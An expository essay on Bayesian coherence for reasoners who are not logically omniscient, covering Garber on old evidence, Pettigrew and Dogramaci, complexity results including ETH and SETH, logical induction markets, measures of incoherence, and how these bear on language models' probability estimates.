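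A system can instead set its threshold according to how often whole answers are correct. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) does this for systems that search for documents before answering. For each question in a calibration set, the method records the highest score that any unsupported claim received. It then picks a cutoff from these scores that is high enough for the desired success rate. With 99 calibration questions and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th score from the bottom. The system keeps only claims that score above the cutoff. If new questions resemble the calibration questions, at least 90% of its answers should contain no unsupported claim, even if errors within an answer are not independent. However, an empty answer counts as a success, so a system could meet the target by keeping very few claims.

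A chain of reasoning can reach the right answer even if a step is wrong, so high confidence in the answer doesn't guarantee that the steps are correct. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) therefore estimates confidence for each step. Token probabilities can be misleading for this purpose because they may be high for a step based on a common misconception and low for a valid but unusual one.

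*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) finds that the gap between confidence based on token probabilities and actual accuracy grows with each step. It also measures how often five answers sampled at each step agree. Agreement at the first step hardly predicts whether the final answer will be right. A chain that ends correctly has higher agreement than one that ends incorrectly in only about 55% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. Both results are measured against the correctness of the final answer, because the researchers had no labels for individual steps. The growing gap therefore shows that token probabilities become a worse forecast of the final answer, but it does not show that they become a worse measure of whether each step is correct.

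## The problem of logical omniscience

Monotonicity and Adams's bound both depend on which claims entail which, and they apply even to entailments that nobody has noticed. Coherence over all claims therefore requires logical omniscience, which no actual reasoner has. Philosophers disagree about whether to keep this standard as an ideal or replace it.

### Certainty about unproved theorems

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, asks whether it was irrational, before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, to be less confident in the theorem than in the axioms it follows from. Monotonicity implies that it was. His other example is the axiom of choice, the well-ordering theorem and Zorn's lemma. The mathematician Jerry Bona joked that the first is obviously true, the second is obviously false, and nobody can tell about the third. The three are equivalent given the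 other usual axioms of set theory, so coherence required equal confidence in all of them even before anyone had proved the equivalence.

*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) describes a first-year logic student who has to find out whether a short formula is true in every case. The student knows how to draw up a truth table, and this one has four rows. It seems reasonable for the student to start out unsure and grow more confident as each row comes out true, but coherence requires the student to be certain before checking the first row.

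The requirement causes little trouble when all the logical relations are easy to see. Anyone who understands coin tosses can see that "heads on the first two tosses" entails "heads on the first toss". Pettigrew notes that people first applied Bayesian methods to problems like this one.

### How hard it is to test for coherence

Suppose a system gives probabilities to n claims built from simpler sentences with "and", "or" and "not". Each row of the truth table marks every simpler sentence as true or false. The probabilities are coherent if a total weight of 1 can be divided among the rows so that each claim's probability equals the total weight of the rows where it is true. If this is possible, it can be done by giving weight to at most n + 1 rows, so a solution is short and easy to check.

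Finding a solution is much harder. A system that gives probability 1 to one long formula is coherent only if the formula is true in at least one row of its truth table. Deciding whether such a row exists is the *satisfiability problem*, so any test for coherence is also a test for satisfiability. With 300 simple sentences, the table has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

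George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that testing coherence is *NP-complete*. This means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and that a fast method of finding solutions would yield a fast method for every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. A method is "fast" here if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. No one knows whether such a method exists, which is the P versus NP question. Testing for monotonicity alone is no easier, because the rule applies to A and B only when "A and not B" cannot be true, and checking that is the satisfiability problem again.

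The problem is harder in first-order logic, which adds "every" and "some", and more computing power would not solve it. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every first-order sentence, whether it is valid. A program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually find one for any valid sentence, but it may search forever if the sentence is not valid. It is also impossible for a program to assign coherent probabilities to all sentences of arithmetic while assigning probability 1 to the usual axioms.

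### Two hypotheses about satisfiability

Computer scientists used to say that satisfiability, a logic problem, probably takes exponential time. The history of this conjecture shows how people form reasonable opinions about mathematical claims they cannot yet prove or refute.

A *3-SAT* formula joins many clauses with "and", and each clause joins up to three variables or their negations with "or". In *k-SAT*, each clause can have up to k of them. Trying every combination of true and false for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives two hypotheses about how far an algorithm can improve on this:

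- *Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH):* for some number c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.
- *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH):* for every ε above 0, there is a clause length k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. In other words, as clauses get longer, no algorithm does much better than trying everything.

SETH entails ETH, but this takes a proof, because SETH is about long clauses and ETH is about clauses of three. If ETH is false, 3-SAT has algorithms with exponents as small as one likes, and the proof shows that k-SAT then does too, which makes SETH false. One can split a long clause by adding a variable, so that "a or b or c or d" becomes "a or b or x" and "not x or c or d". But a formula with very many clauses would need very many new variables, and the running time depends on the number of variables. The sparsification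 lemma solves this by breaking any k-SAT formula into a manageable number of formulas whose clauses are only proportional in number to the variables. Splitting those clauses adds few enough variables that the 3-SAT algorithms stay fast.

Before seeing this proof, someone could sensibly have given SETH a credence of 0.60 and ETH a credence of 0.50. Algorithms for 3-SAT were improving, while long clauses seemed to leave little to exploit. Once she knew the theorem, she had to change at least one figure. (The name "strong" is a hint, of course, but a hint from people who already knew.)

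Before the refutation, experts were divided about SETH but not much about ETH. Bill Gasarch called ETH widely believed in a note from about 2024, which he printed in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He said he believed it himself, mainly because many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed. Ryan Williams said in *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a talk from about 2014, that he thought SETH was false and that this was a minority view.

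Williams also published numerical odds for several open problems in 2018. In Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018), Fortnow reports two of them, 20% for P = NP and 80% for NEXP = coNEXP. Fortnow thought the first figure nearly 20 points too high. NEXP = coNEXP means, roughly, that every easily describable tautology has a short proof. P = NP entails it, by a standard argument, so Williams's two figures are consistent with monotonicity. In a passage quoted on Stack Exchange, Williams called his numbers "nothing too rigorous" and said that the relative measure between problems, which is what monotonicity constrains, mattered more.

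### The refutation

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted ETH with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than cn for every c above 0. The credence anyone should have in ETH fell to 0, and by monotonicity so did the credence in SETH. The algorithm also refutes SETH directly, without the theorem that connects the two, because it solves k-SAT for every fixed k.

The refutation also removed a lower bound on the probability of many other claims. ETH entails, for example, that no method can find a group of k mutually connected points in a large network much faster than checking every group of k points. Anyone who knew this had to be at least as confident in that claim as in ETH. The lower bound is now 0, which leaves the claim's probability open. As Fortnow points out, the implications of ETH and SETH can still be true even though both hypotheses failed.

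Nothing has changed in practice for anyone who wants to test credences for coherence. Stefan Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far too many for any computer to store. The result also does not extend to all NP-complete problems, since translating some of them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

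Taken literally, coherence required much more than giving SETH no more credence than ETH. Given the axioms of mathematics, ETH is false in every possible case, so a coherent reasoner who accepted those axioms would have given it a credence of 0 in 1999, when Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced it. A claim that is false in every possible case entails every other claim, so ETH entailed SETH, and the two had to have equal credences from the start. A computer scientist who believed ETH and doubted SETH was therefore incoherent, even though they were weighing the evidence sensibly.

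### Savage's digit and Hacking's reply

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory of personal probability, raised the problem in 1967. To comply fully with the theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must calculate it, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Coherence requires a probability of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine, but almost anyone who hasn't done the calculation would give each digit 0.1.

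Ian Hacking argued in the same year that the betting argument does not require this. A Dutch book loses money in every possible case, and the standard argument counts only cases that are logically possible. Hacking counted every case that is *personally possible*, meaning the person has not yet ruled it out. Someone who has not calculated the digit has ten such cases. If she bets at odds of 0.1 on each, she cannot tell which of her bets are sure to lose, although a mathematician can.

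Pettigrew extends this idea to the accuracy argument. A theorem by de Finetti about bets and one by Predd and colleagues about accuracy together imply that credences escape both arguments exactly when they are a weighted average of the truth values in the personally possible cases. In Pettigrew's example, someone has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B". If she has not noticed how C is built, there are eight personally possible cases and any credences are allowed, even a lower one for C than for A. Once she sees that C is "A or B", four cases are ruled out. Monotonicity then requires her credence in C to be at least as high as her credence in A and her credence in B, and it can be no higher than their sum. When she also learns that A and B exclude each other, her credence in C must equal that sum.

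Dogramaci objects that such a rule is empty, because for any claim, there could be someone who has not ruled out that it is false. Pettigrew replies that the rule still requires each person to be certain of the logical truths she has established, even though there is no logical truth that it requires everyone to be certain of. For example, a logic teacher breaks the rule if she has proved a formula many times and then, through some lapse, gives it a credence of 0.5.

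### Old evidence

Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for a small shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. Most people would say that this supported the theory. But Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that the usual definition of support rules it out. If the evidence E is already known, Pr(E) is 1, and for any theory T

Pr(T | E) = Pr(T and E) / Pr(E) = Pr(T).

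*Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (Garber, 1983) separates two problems. The first is why Mercury's orbit still counts as evidence for general relativity today, when everyone has long since taken it into account. Garber accepts the answer that the orbit would raise our confidence in the theory if we had not known about it. The second is how Einstein's confidence in the theory could rise in 1915, when he already knew about the orbit. Asking what would have happened if he had not known does not explain this, because his confidence actually rose.

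Garber answers that Einstein instead learned that his theory entails the shift. A logically omniscient physicist could not have learned this, since he would have seen it as soon as he thought of the theory. The assumption of omniscience, which many philosophers had accepted as a harmless simplification, therefore also makes it harder to describe ordinary scientific evidence. Garber also thought it absurd to treat logical ignorance as irrational and factual ignorance as merely unfortunate. Not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many books are in the Library of Congress.

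### Garber's construction

Garber begins with a small language that contains only the claims at issue in an investigation. He compares this to a pocket calculator, as opposed to a scientific robot that has opinions about everything. He then adds "T entails E" as another basic sentence. Its structure and meaning don't affect the probability function, just as the inner structure of T doesn't. Every way of making the basic sentences true or false counts as a possible state of the world, so "T entails E" can have any probability from 0 to 1 without exposing anyone to a Dutch book.

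So far nothing connects the new sentence to entailment. Garber therefore requires that

Pr(E | T and "T entails E") = 1.

Someone who is certain of a theory, and certain that it entails a result, must then be certain of the result. Several other sensible rules follow, such as the rule that a claim that entails two contradictory things must be false. Garber proves that, even with the extra requirement, every entailment sentence can have a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except the sentence that a tautology entails a contradiction, which must get 0.

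The table gives invented credences for a physicist who already knows E but does not know whether T entails it.

| | T entails E | T does not entail E |
|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| T is false | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Her credence in T is 0.30. When she works out that T entails E, she keeps only the first column, and her credence in T rises to 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67.

The construction also shows how strongly monotonicity binds someone who is unsure about an entailment. If A can be true and B false only where A does not entail B, then

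Pr(A) − Pr(B) ≤ 1 − Pr(A entails B).

Someone with a credence of 0.60 in SETH and 0.50 in ETH is therefore coherent, in Garber's sense, only if she gives a probability of at least 0.10 to SETH not entailing ETH. The permitted gap shrinks as she becomes more confident of the entailment, and disappears when she is certain of it. This seems to describe how people treat a half-checked proof better than a rule that applies either fully or not at all.

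### Objections to Garber

The rise in the physicist's confidence depends on the numbers. If the top row were 0.05 and 0.25 and the bottom row 0.25 and 0.45, her credence in T would start at 0.30 as before, but learning that T entails E would lower it to about 0.17. Garber shows that learning an entailment can support a theory, but not that it must. Richard Jeffrey and John Earman later added assumptions that guarantee a rise. Applying their results to Einstein requires showing that his opinions fitted those assumptions, which is difficult.

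The requirement that links the new sentence to entailment is also weak. It would still hold if "T entails E" meant just "E", since the probability of E given T and E is 1. Garber acknowledges that his condition does not guarantee that the sentence expresses any implication, so the reasoner has to supply that meaning herself. Pettigrew adds that Garber's method cannot describe how she comes to understand the meaning, because until she does, none of the sentences she considers expresses what she is about to learn.

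A more basic limitation is that Garber's reasoner must still be certain of every tautology built from her basic sentences. With five sentences, this means checking 32 rows of a truth table, but with 300 she faces the same NP-complete problem as before. Garber avoids this problem by keeping each investigation small. That is reasonable for a physicist with one theory, but a language model answers questions on any subject, so it is much closer to the scientific robot than to the pocket calculator.

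### How to revise after learning a theorem

Someone with a credence of 0.60 in SETH and 0.50 in ETH must revise at least one of them on discovering that SETH entails ETH, but the entailment doesn't determine how. She could raise her credence in ETH, lower her credence in SETH, or do both. Garber considered a model in which a person who learns an entailment makes whatever changes restore coherence, and rejected it partly because it gives little guidance. The model also fails for old evidence. If E is already certain, learning that a theory entails E requires no change to restore coherence, so Einstein's discovery would have had no effect.

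Pettigrew's rule is more definite. A person should treat her credences as derived from weights on the cases she has left open, remove the weight from any case she rules out, and scale up the others in proportion. Anyone who plans to do something else can be given a set of bets, some made before the discovery and some after, that together lose her money in every personally possible case. The weights below are one set that yields 0.60 and 0.50.

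| | Before the theorem | After the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Both hypotheses true | 0.40 | 0.500 |
| Only SETH true | 0.20 | 0 |
| Only ETH true | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Both false | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Credence in SETH | 0.60 | 0.500 |
| Credence in ETH | 0.50 | 0.625 |

Other weights that yield 0.60 and 0.50 lead to different results. SETH could end anywhere from 0.20 to about 0.56, and ETH anywhere from about 0.56 to 1. But SETH always falls and ETH always rises, so someone who leaves SETH at 0.60 and raises ETH to match has not followed the rule.

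This way of ruling out cases cannot replace Garber's. Einstein was certain of the shift in Mercury's orbit, so he already gave no weight to the case in which his theory was true and the shift was not real. Ruling that case out again would have changed nothing. Pettigrew therefore keeps both kinds of learning.

### Omniscience as an ideal

Declan Smithies and David Christensen defend the requirement of logical omniscience as part of ideal rationality. Christensen compares two people who are both confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger. One of them, Kelly, is also confident that she is near such a cub. Neither person reaches the true conclusion that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has made a mistake in reasoning. Christensen thinks that removing all mistakes of this kind would, in the limit, produce logical omniscience.

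A related argument starts from the idea that a rational person should accept whatever follows from her beliefs by one simple step. In first-order logic, a series of such steps is enough to reach any consequence of her beliefs, so if she never failed to take a step, she would end up believing every consequence.

Dogramaci replies that Kelly is at fault because she ought to care whether she is in danger. Following Gilbert Harman, he thinks people have no duty to fill their minds with consequences of their beliefs that do not interest them, such as "birds fly or the moon is cheese". They must accept a consequence only if it interests them, or should, and it is either simple or one they have recognized. He also distinguishes perfect rationality from unlimited computing power. A perfectly rational person need not be fast, because "Calculate faster!" is not a norm of rationality.

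Christensen also compares ideal rationality to ideal chess, which no human can play. Dogramaci answers that a chess player has to make some move, whereas a believer doesn't have to form an opinion. This answer is less convincing for an AI system, because a user who asks it for a probability is asking it to form one. The system could decline, but it would be of little use on open questions if it did so whenever it had not settled the logic.

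The accuracy argument might seem to favor Smithies and Christensen, since incoherent credences are less accurate than some alternative in every logically possible case. Dogramaci replies that an accurate belief need not be rational. Before Fermat's Last Theorem was proved, a person who was certain of it on a hunch had an accurate belief but not a rational one. The same point applies in reverse to ETH. In 1999, someone who gave it a credence of 0.05 for no good reason was closer to the omniscient figure than an expert who gave it 0.90, but the expert had better grounds. An ideal that ranks the guesser above the expert is a poor guide for anyone who falls short of it. Measures of how incoherent a set of credences is, and the method of logical induction, are attempts to find better guides.

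### When logical ignorance is a fault

Dogramaci revives Hacking's rule that people need to be certain of a logical truth only if they know it is one, and need to add the probabilities of two claims only if they know the claims exclude each other. Monotonicity would likewise bind only people who know of the entailment. Dogramaci adds that people should revise their credences as they acquire proofs.

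This rule gives the right result for SETH and ETH before and after the theorem, but it might seem to reward laziness, because someone who never thinks about logic never acquires any obligations. Pettigrew answers with a theorem of I. J. Good's, which says that a person should expect free information to leave her later decisions at least as good, and to improve them if it might change what she does. Reasoning takes time and effort, but she should still do it whenever the expected improvement outweighs that effort.

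Suppose a ticket costs $2 and pays $10 if Savage's remote digit of π is 7. A person with a credence of 0.1 that it is 7 should value the ticket at only $1, so without calculating the digit she should refuse the ticket and gain nothing. If she calculates first, there is a 10% chance that she finds a 7 and can buy the ticket for a gain of $8, so the calculation is worth $0.80 to her. She is at fault for skipping it if it costs less than that, and would be wasting money on it if it costs more.

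The same principle requires logical omniscience of a being that could reason instantly and without using any resources. It does not require such a being to know all facts, because making observations would still take resources. Pettigrew thus reaches Smithies's conclusion that ideal agents must be omniscient about logic but need not be omniscient about the world, though only for agents with no limits on computation. Every AI system has such limits, since each step of its reasoning uses computing time.

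Pettigrew considers the objection that a person might not realize that a claim is true in every case she has left open, so requiring her to be certain of it would still be too demanding. He replies that this cannot happen, because her own thinking ruled out the other cases. His reply seems wrong when she ruled them out in separate steps. For example, someone who has read the rules and clues of a sudoku puzzle has ruled out every grid that breaks any of them. A proper puzzle has only one solution, so by this standard she should already be certain of every digit. Pettigrew could say that a clue rules out a grid only once she notices the conflict, but he deliberately leaves open how reasoning rules out cases.

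### Limited reasoning and fragmented belief

Mattias Skipper and Jens Christian Bjerring object, as Pettigrew reports, that Hacking's view does not capture what ordinary people can and cannot infer. Their approach ties the demands on a person's credences to what she can work out with the resources she has. A sudoku solver would have to be certain of the digits she could fill in with a little thought, but not of the whole grid.

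The difficulty is deciding how much reasoning to require. A proof that SETH entails ETH is short for someone who can cite the sparsification lemma and very long for someone who has to discover it. The number of steps also depends on which steps one allows. For a language model, the amount of text it may generate before it answers is at least a natural unit, and a user can reasonably expect more consistency from a system that has had room to work through the problem. But the same number of words can contain very different amounts of reasoning.

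Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo observe that people can use a piece of information for some purposes and not for others. For example, most English speakers can spell "dreamt", but few can quickly name a word that ends in "mt". Elga and Rayo therefore represent a person's state of mind with several credence functions, each of which guides her choices in different circumstances. As her attention shifts, further obvious logical facts become available to her, and she can choose what to think about next based on what is likely to be worth the effort.

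This complicates Hacking's rule, because whether a person knows of an entailment can depend on what she is doing. A language model could correctly answer that SETH entails ETH, yet report a higher probability for SETH than for ETH when asked about each in a separate conversation. On Elga and Rayo's view, the theorem may be available to the model when it answers the question about entailment but not when it reports the probabilities. That would explain the inconsistency, but it would not make the probabilities any safer to use. The explanation is much less plausible if both hypotheses and the theorem appear in the same conversation and the model still gives SETH the higher probability.

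## Standards of coherence for reasoners with limited computation

No reasoner with limited computing power can be coherent over all claims, so researchers have proposed weaker standards. Some require coherence only among certain sentences, or limit which opponents may bet against the reasoner. Others keep full coherence as the goal and measure how far a set of credences falls short of it.

### A limited stock of sentences

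The philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed in 2004 that credences need to be coherent only relative to a limited stock of sentences. An entailment constrains the reasoner only if it has a proof that stays within the stock. Suppose a computer scientist's stock contains SETH and ETH, two hypotheses about satisfiability, but not the sparsification lemma, which is used to prove that SETH entails ETH. She may then give SETH a credence of 0.60 and ETH 0.50. Once she adds the lemma and the other steps of the proof, her credence in SETH can no longer be higher than her credence in ETH. Unlike Garber's construction, Gaifman's proposal also lets her be uncertain about tautologies whose proofs go outside the stock.

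Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, object that a real person's uncertainty about mathematics need not fit any such restricted set of rules. Someone can miss a two-line proof and still know the conclusion of a fifty-page one. They add that the proposal lacks a decision theory, so it is unclear how the reasoner should act on her modified probabilities.

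### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduces a standard of the same name for credences that improve over time. Roughly, nobody with limited computing power should be able to profit forever by betting against them. The standard puts no limit on the sentences that can be given credences.

The method treats each sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, as an asset. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false. Every day the reasoner announces a price for each sentence, and that price is its credence. A credence of 50% means that anyone may buy or sell a share that day for 50 cents (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*). Meanwhile, a *deductive process*, such as a program that searches through proofs, keeps adding theorems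 to a list. It reaches every theorem eventually, but some may take a very long time.

Before any proof arrives, the value of a trader's shares is calculated under every assignment of true and false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed by that day. Suppose that A entails B, that a share in A costs $0.60 and that a share in B costs $0.50. A trader who sells A and buys B gains $0.10 up front. Until the process proves "if A then B", the possible assignments include one where A is true and B is false, which would leave the trader $0.90 down. The proof rules out that case, so the trader is then sure to gain at least $0.10.

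*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why the market values shares this way. If shares paid out only when a proof arrived, their prices would forecast whether a sentence is provable, not whether it is true. Some sentences of arithmetic have neither a proof nor a refutation, so shares in such a sentence and in its negation would both be worthless. In logical induction, a pair made up of one share of each is worth exactly $1 in every possible case, so a trader could profit if the sum of the two prices stayed away from $1.

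A *trader* is a program that decides each day, from the prices so far, which shares to buy and sell. It *exploits* the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible profits grow without limit. A trader is *efficient* if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and a market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it. Because of the cap on losses, a trader does not count as exploiting the market if it merely stakes more and more on an unsettled claim. The cap on computing time is necessary because a trader with far more computing power than the market could work out answers the market had not reached.

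### How the algorithm sets prices

For any single trader, the algorithm can find prices at which that trader has no reason to trade. It combines many traders into one "supertrader", adding more each day, and finds prices at which the supertrader has no reason to trade.

Two traders might disagree about how likely a sentence is to be true. At price p, one buys 10 × (0.70 − p) shares and the other buys 10 × (0.40 − p), where a negative number means selling. At a price of $0.55, the first buys 1.5 shares and the second sells 1.5, so the supertrader makes no net trade. If the sentence turns out to be true, the second trader loses about $0.68. The algorithm gives each trader a budget, so one that keeps losing eventually stops affecting the prices. Traders' orders have to change smoothly as prices change, and a fixed-point theorem then guarantees that suitable prices exist for all the sentences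 at once.

### What a logical inductor achieves

Each price eventually settles. If a price kept falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, making at least $0.20 each time.

The prices the market settles on are coherent, so they respect monotonicity. If A entails B but A's price settled at $0.60 and B's at $0.50, a trader could sell A and buy B every day once "if A then B" was proved. Each pair of trades would add at least $0.10 to the trader's guaranteed profit.

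A logical inductor also learns patterns before it can check them. Consider a program that prints only even numbers but runs so slowly that its nth output appears years after day n. A trader who bought "the nth output is even" whenever it was cheap would keep making money as the results came in. The price of that sentence on day n must therefore approach $1 as n grows, even though neither the market nor the deductive process has computed the output yet. If no efficient method predicts the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is 7" approaches $0.10. A fully coherent reasoner could not hold this credence, as Savage's example showed.

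The calibration guarantee is weaker than one might expect. Take a series of sentences, one for each day, that an efficient program can write down and the deductive process eventually settles. Suppose the price is between $0.79 and $0.81 on infinitely many days. Among the sentences for those days, the running fraction that are true must return to that range, or arbitrarily close to it, infinitely often. If the fraction converges, its limit is in that range. But it can drift away between returns, because the deductive process may settle a sentence long after the bets on it are made.

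### Why the guarantees are of little practical use

All these guarantees concern the long run. A trader can make only a finite profit in a finite number of days, so a market could set any prices on those days, even random ones for the first million years, and still be a logical inductor. An AI system that gives A 0.60 and B 0.50 today has therefore not violated the criterion, and no finite record of its figures could prove a violation. The forum post *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* makes the related point that any computable method that approaches coherent probabilities is open to some Dutch book at every moment, although each particular one eventually disappears.

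The algorithm is also far too slow to use, because it finds prices by brute-force search while simulating an ever-growing number of traders. It is valuable as a proof that a computable market can meet the criterion.

Other work also uses bets on mathematics but sets them up differently. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, models fair bets on unproved statements and considers arbitrage by traders with limited computing power. He connects this with Doron Zeilberger's "semi-rigorous" proofs, which would establish a theorem only with high probability, and argues that they would be partly subjective. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* instead has people bet on a game between a verifier and a falsifier. For "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", the falsifier would choose an even number and the verifier would have to find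 two primes that add up to it. Neither paper provides a test that could be applied to a model's answers today.

### Measuring incoherence

Someone who thinks three outcomes are equally likely might report a probability of 0.33 for each. These figures are incoherent because they add up to 0.99 instead of 1. Rounding to ten decimal places rather than two would also give incoherent figures. Seidenfeld and colleagues ask whether the two sets of figures are equally defective. Most people would say they aren't, but the usual definition of coherence doesn't distinguish between them.

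*Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) measures incoherence by the size of the sure loss. Suppose a bookmaker will pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if a patient has pneumonia, and $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if the patient does not. A gambler who sells him both collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whether or not the patient has pneumonia, so the bookmaker loses $0.20. Doubling the bets would double the loss without making his opinions any less coherent, so the measure divides the loss by the size of the bets. The *rate of incoherence* is the highest ratio that any combination of bets can produce, which in this example comes from equal bets on the two tickets.

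There are several reasonable ways to measure the size of the bets, and they give very different rates for the same opinions.

| Size of each bet | Loss divided by the total size | Loss divided by the largest bet |
|---|---|---|
| Amount the ticket pays | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Most the bookmaker could lose on it | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Most the gambler could lose on it | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The choice of measure matters a good deal for logical claims. Whether the bookmaker offers $0.001 or $0.90 for a ticket on a contradiction, both measures based on possible losses give a rate of 1. Dividing the guaranteed loss by what the ticket pays gives 0.001 and 0.90 respectively, which seems much more sensible.

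Even that measure, like full coherence, gives a better score to a lucky guess than to an honest admission of ignorance. Someone who gives each of the ten possible values of Savage's digit a probability of 0.1 has a rate of 0.90, because the correct value should have had a probability of 1. Someone who picks a value at random and gives it a probability of 0.99 has a rate of only 0.01 if the guess is right.

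Seidenfeld and colleagues nevertheless propose using rates of incoherence for mathematical uncertainty, and show how calculation can reduce them. In their example, a statistician knows π to five decimal places and wants the sixth. A square with its corners on a circle covers 2/π of the circle's area. An assistant picks 10¹⁶ random points in the circle and reports that a fraction of about 0.6366198 fell in the square. An ordinary Bayesian calculation then gives a probability of more than 99.9% that the true fraction is between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990, and every value in that range makes the sixth decimal of π a 2.

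If the statistician knows that the region is this square, she is incoherent from the start, because the fraction is a mathematical constant and she treats it as an unknown quantity. But as the points accumulate, her credences approach the right value and her rate of incoherence approaches zero, so she can learn a mathematical fact from data in the usual way without first becoming coherent.

### Is less incoherence better?

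In 1996, Lyle Zynda compared coherence to a specification for a perfectly cylindrical machine part. No machinist can meet the specification exactly, but it can still be used to judge some parts better than others. The comparison works only if being closer to coherence brings some benefit, as being closer to a perfect cylinder does.

De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, prove that some ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. One is to move in a straight line towards the nearest coherent credences. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, illustrates this with a person who gives heads and tails a credence of 0.2 each, where the nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5.

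| Credence in heads and in tails | Total Brier score, whichever happens | Sure loss per ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 each | 0.680 | 0.30 |
| 0.22 each | 0.657 | 0.28 |
| 0.49 each | 0.500 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 each | 0.500 | 0 |

Every step brings some of the benefit, so a person who stops halfway is still better off than one who never started.

The theorem can guide the repair of a set of credences, but it can't be used to rank reasoners, because the less incoherent of two reasoners may be the less accurate. Suppose one doctor gives "pneumonia" 0.95 and "no pneumonia" 0.25, while another gives them 0.30 and 0.75. The second doctor is less incoherent, since those figures add up to 1.05, which is closer to 1 than the first doctor's 1.20. But if the patient has pneumonia, the first doctor is more accurate, with a total Brier score of about 0.07 compared with about 1.05 for the second.

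Konek also objects to treating protection from Dutch books as a measure of how useful credences are. Suppose the person in his example knows that the coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads and has to choose between two options. One pays 3 for heads and 4 for tails, and the other costs 1 for heads and pays 6 for tails. Based on her credence of 0.2 in heads, she chooses the second option, which is worth 4.6 on average. If she moves to 0.5 and 0.5, no one can make a Dutch book against her, but based on her new credence in heads, she chooses the first option, which is worth only 3.8. She would do better to keep her 0.2 for heads and raise her 0.2 for tails to 0.8. Konek thinks a small change can save the general argument. One proper scoring rule can measure how accurate credences are and another how well they guide action, and if the two rules are similar enough, some route towards coherence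 improves both accuracy and guidance.

Babic (2021) argues in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* that Bayesian updating can make an incoherent person less coherent. Suppose a doctor assigns probability 0.5 to a positive test result, 0.3 to "positive and infected" and 0.1 to "positive and not infected". The last two should add up to 0.5 but add up to 0.4, and changing each of the three figures by about 0.03 would fix this. If the test is positive and she divides by 0.5, she gets 0.6 for "infected" and 0.2 for "not infected", and now has to change each figure by 0.1. If her credences about a negative result were coherent, a negative test would have left her coherent. She follows the same rule in both cases, so how incoherent she ends up depends on luck. This is compatible with the π example, in which incoherence disappears only after a great deal of data.

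Coherence also takes effort. David Thorstad argues in the British Society for the Philosophy of Science's *Accuracy and Coherence* that people with limited resources often have to trade coherence off against accuracy. A quick rule of thumb may answer most questions accurately but answer related questions inconsistently. An AI system that spends computing time reconciling two confidence figures has less time left to make either one accurate.

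### Limiting the bettor to a few claims

Dragonevskiy combines a limited opponent with a graded measure. The test limits the number of claims in each book, or set of bets, and applies to the credences a system has now, whereas logical induction limits the trader's computing time and assesses long-run behavior. At level k, a bettor may combine bets on at most k claims, which must be related by a rule from an agreed list. A system passes if no such book guarantees the bettor a profit above a small tolerance.

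The invented credences below each fail at the level shown. Dragonevskiy does not list single entailments at level 2, but they fit his definition.

| Level | Claims | Credences | Sure loss per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A claim and its negation | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Two wordings of the same claim | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 2 | A claim and something it entails | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 3 | "A", "C", "A and C" | 0.60, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.03 |
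| 3 | "A", "if A then B", "B" | 0.90, 0.90, 0.70 | 0.03 |

Both level 3 examples pass every test at level 2. In the first, the conjunction is less probable than either of its parts, as monotonicity requires. But Adams's bound requires its probability to be at least 0.20. A bettor can sell one ticket on A and one on C for a total of $1.20 and buy one on "A and C" for $0.10, leaving her with $1.10. If both claims are true, she pays out $2 and collects $1. If only one is true, she pays out $1. She gains at least $0.10 on the three tickets.

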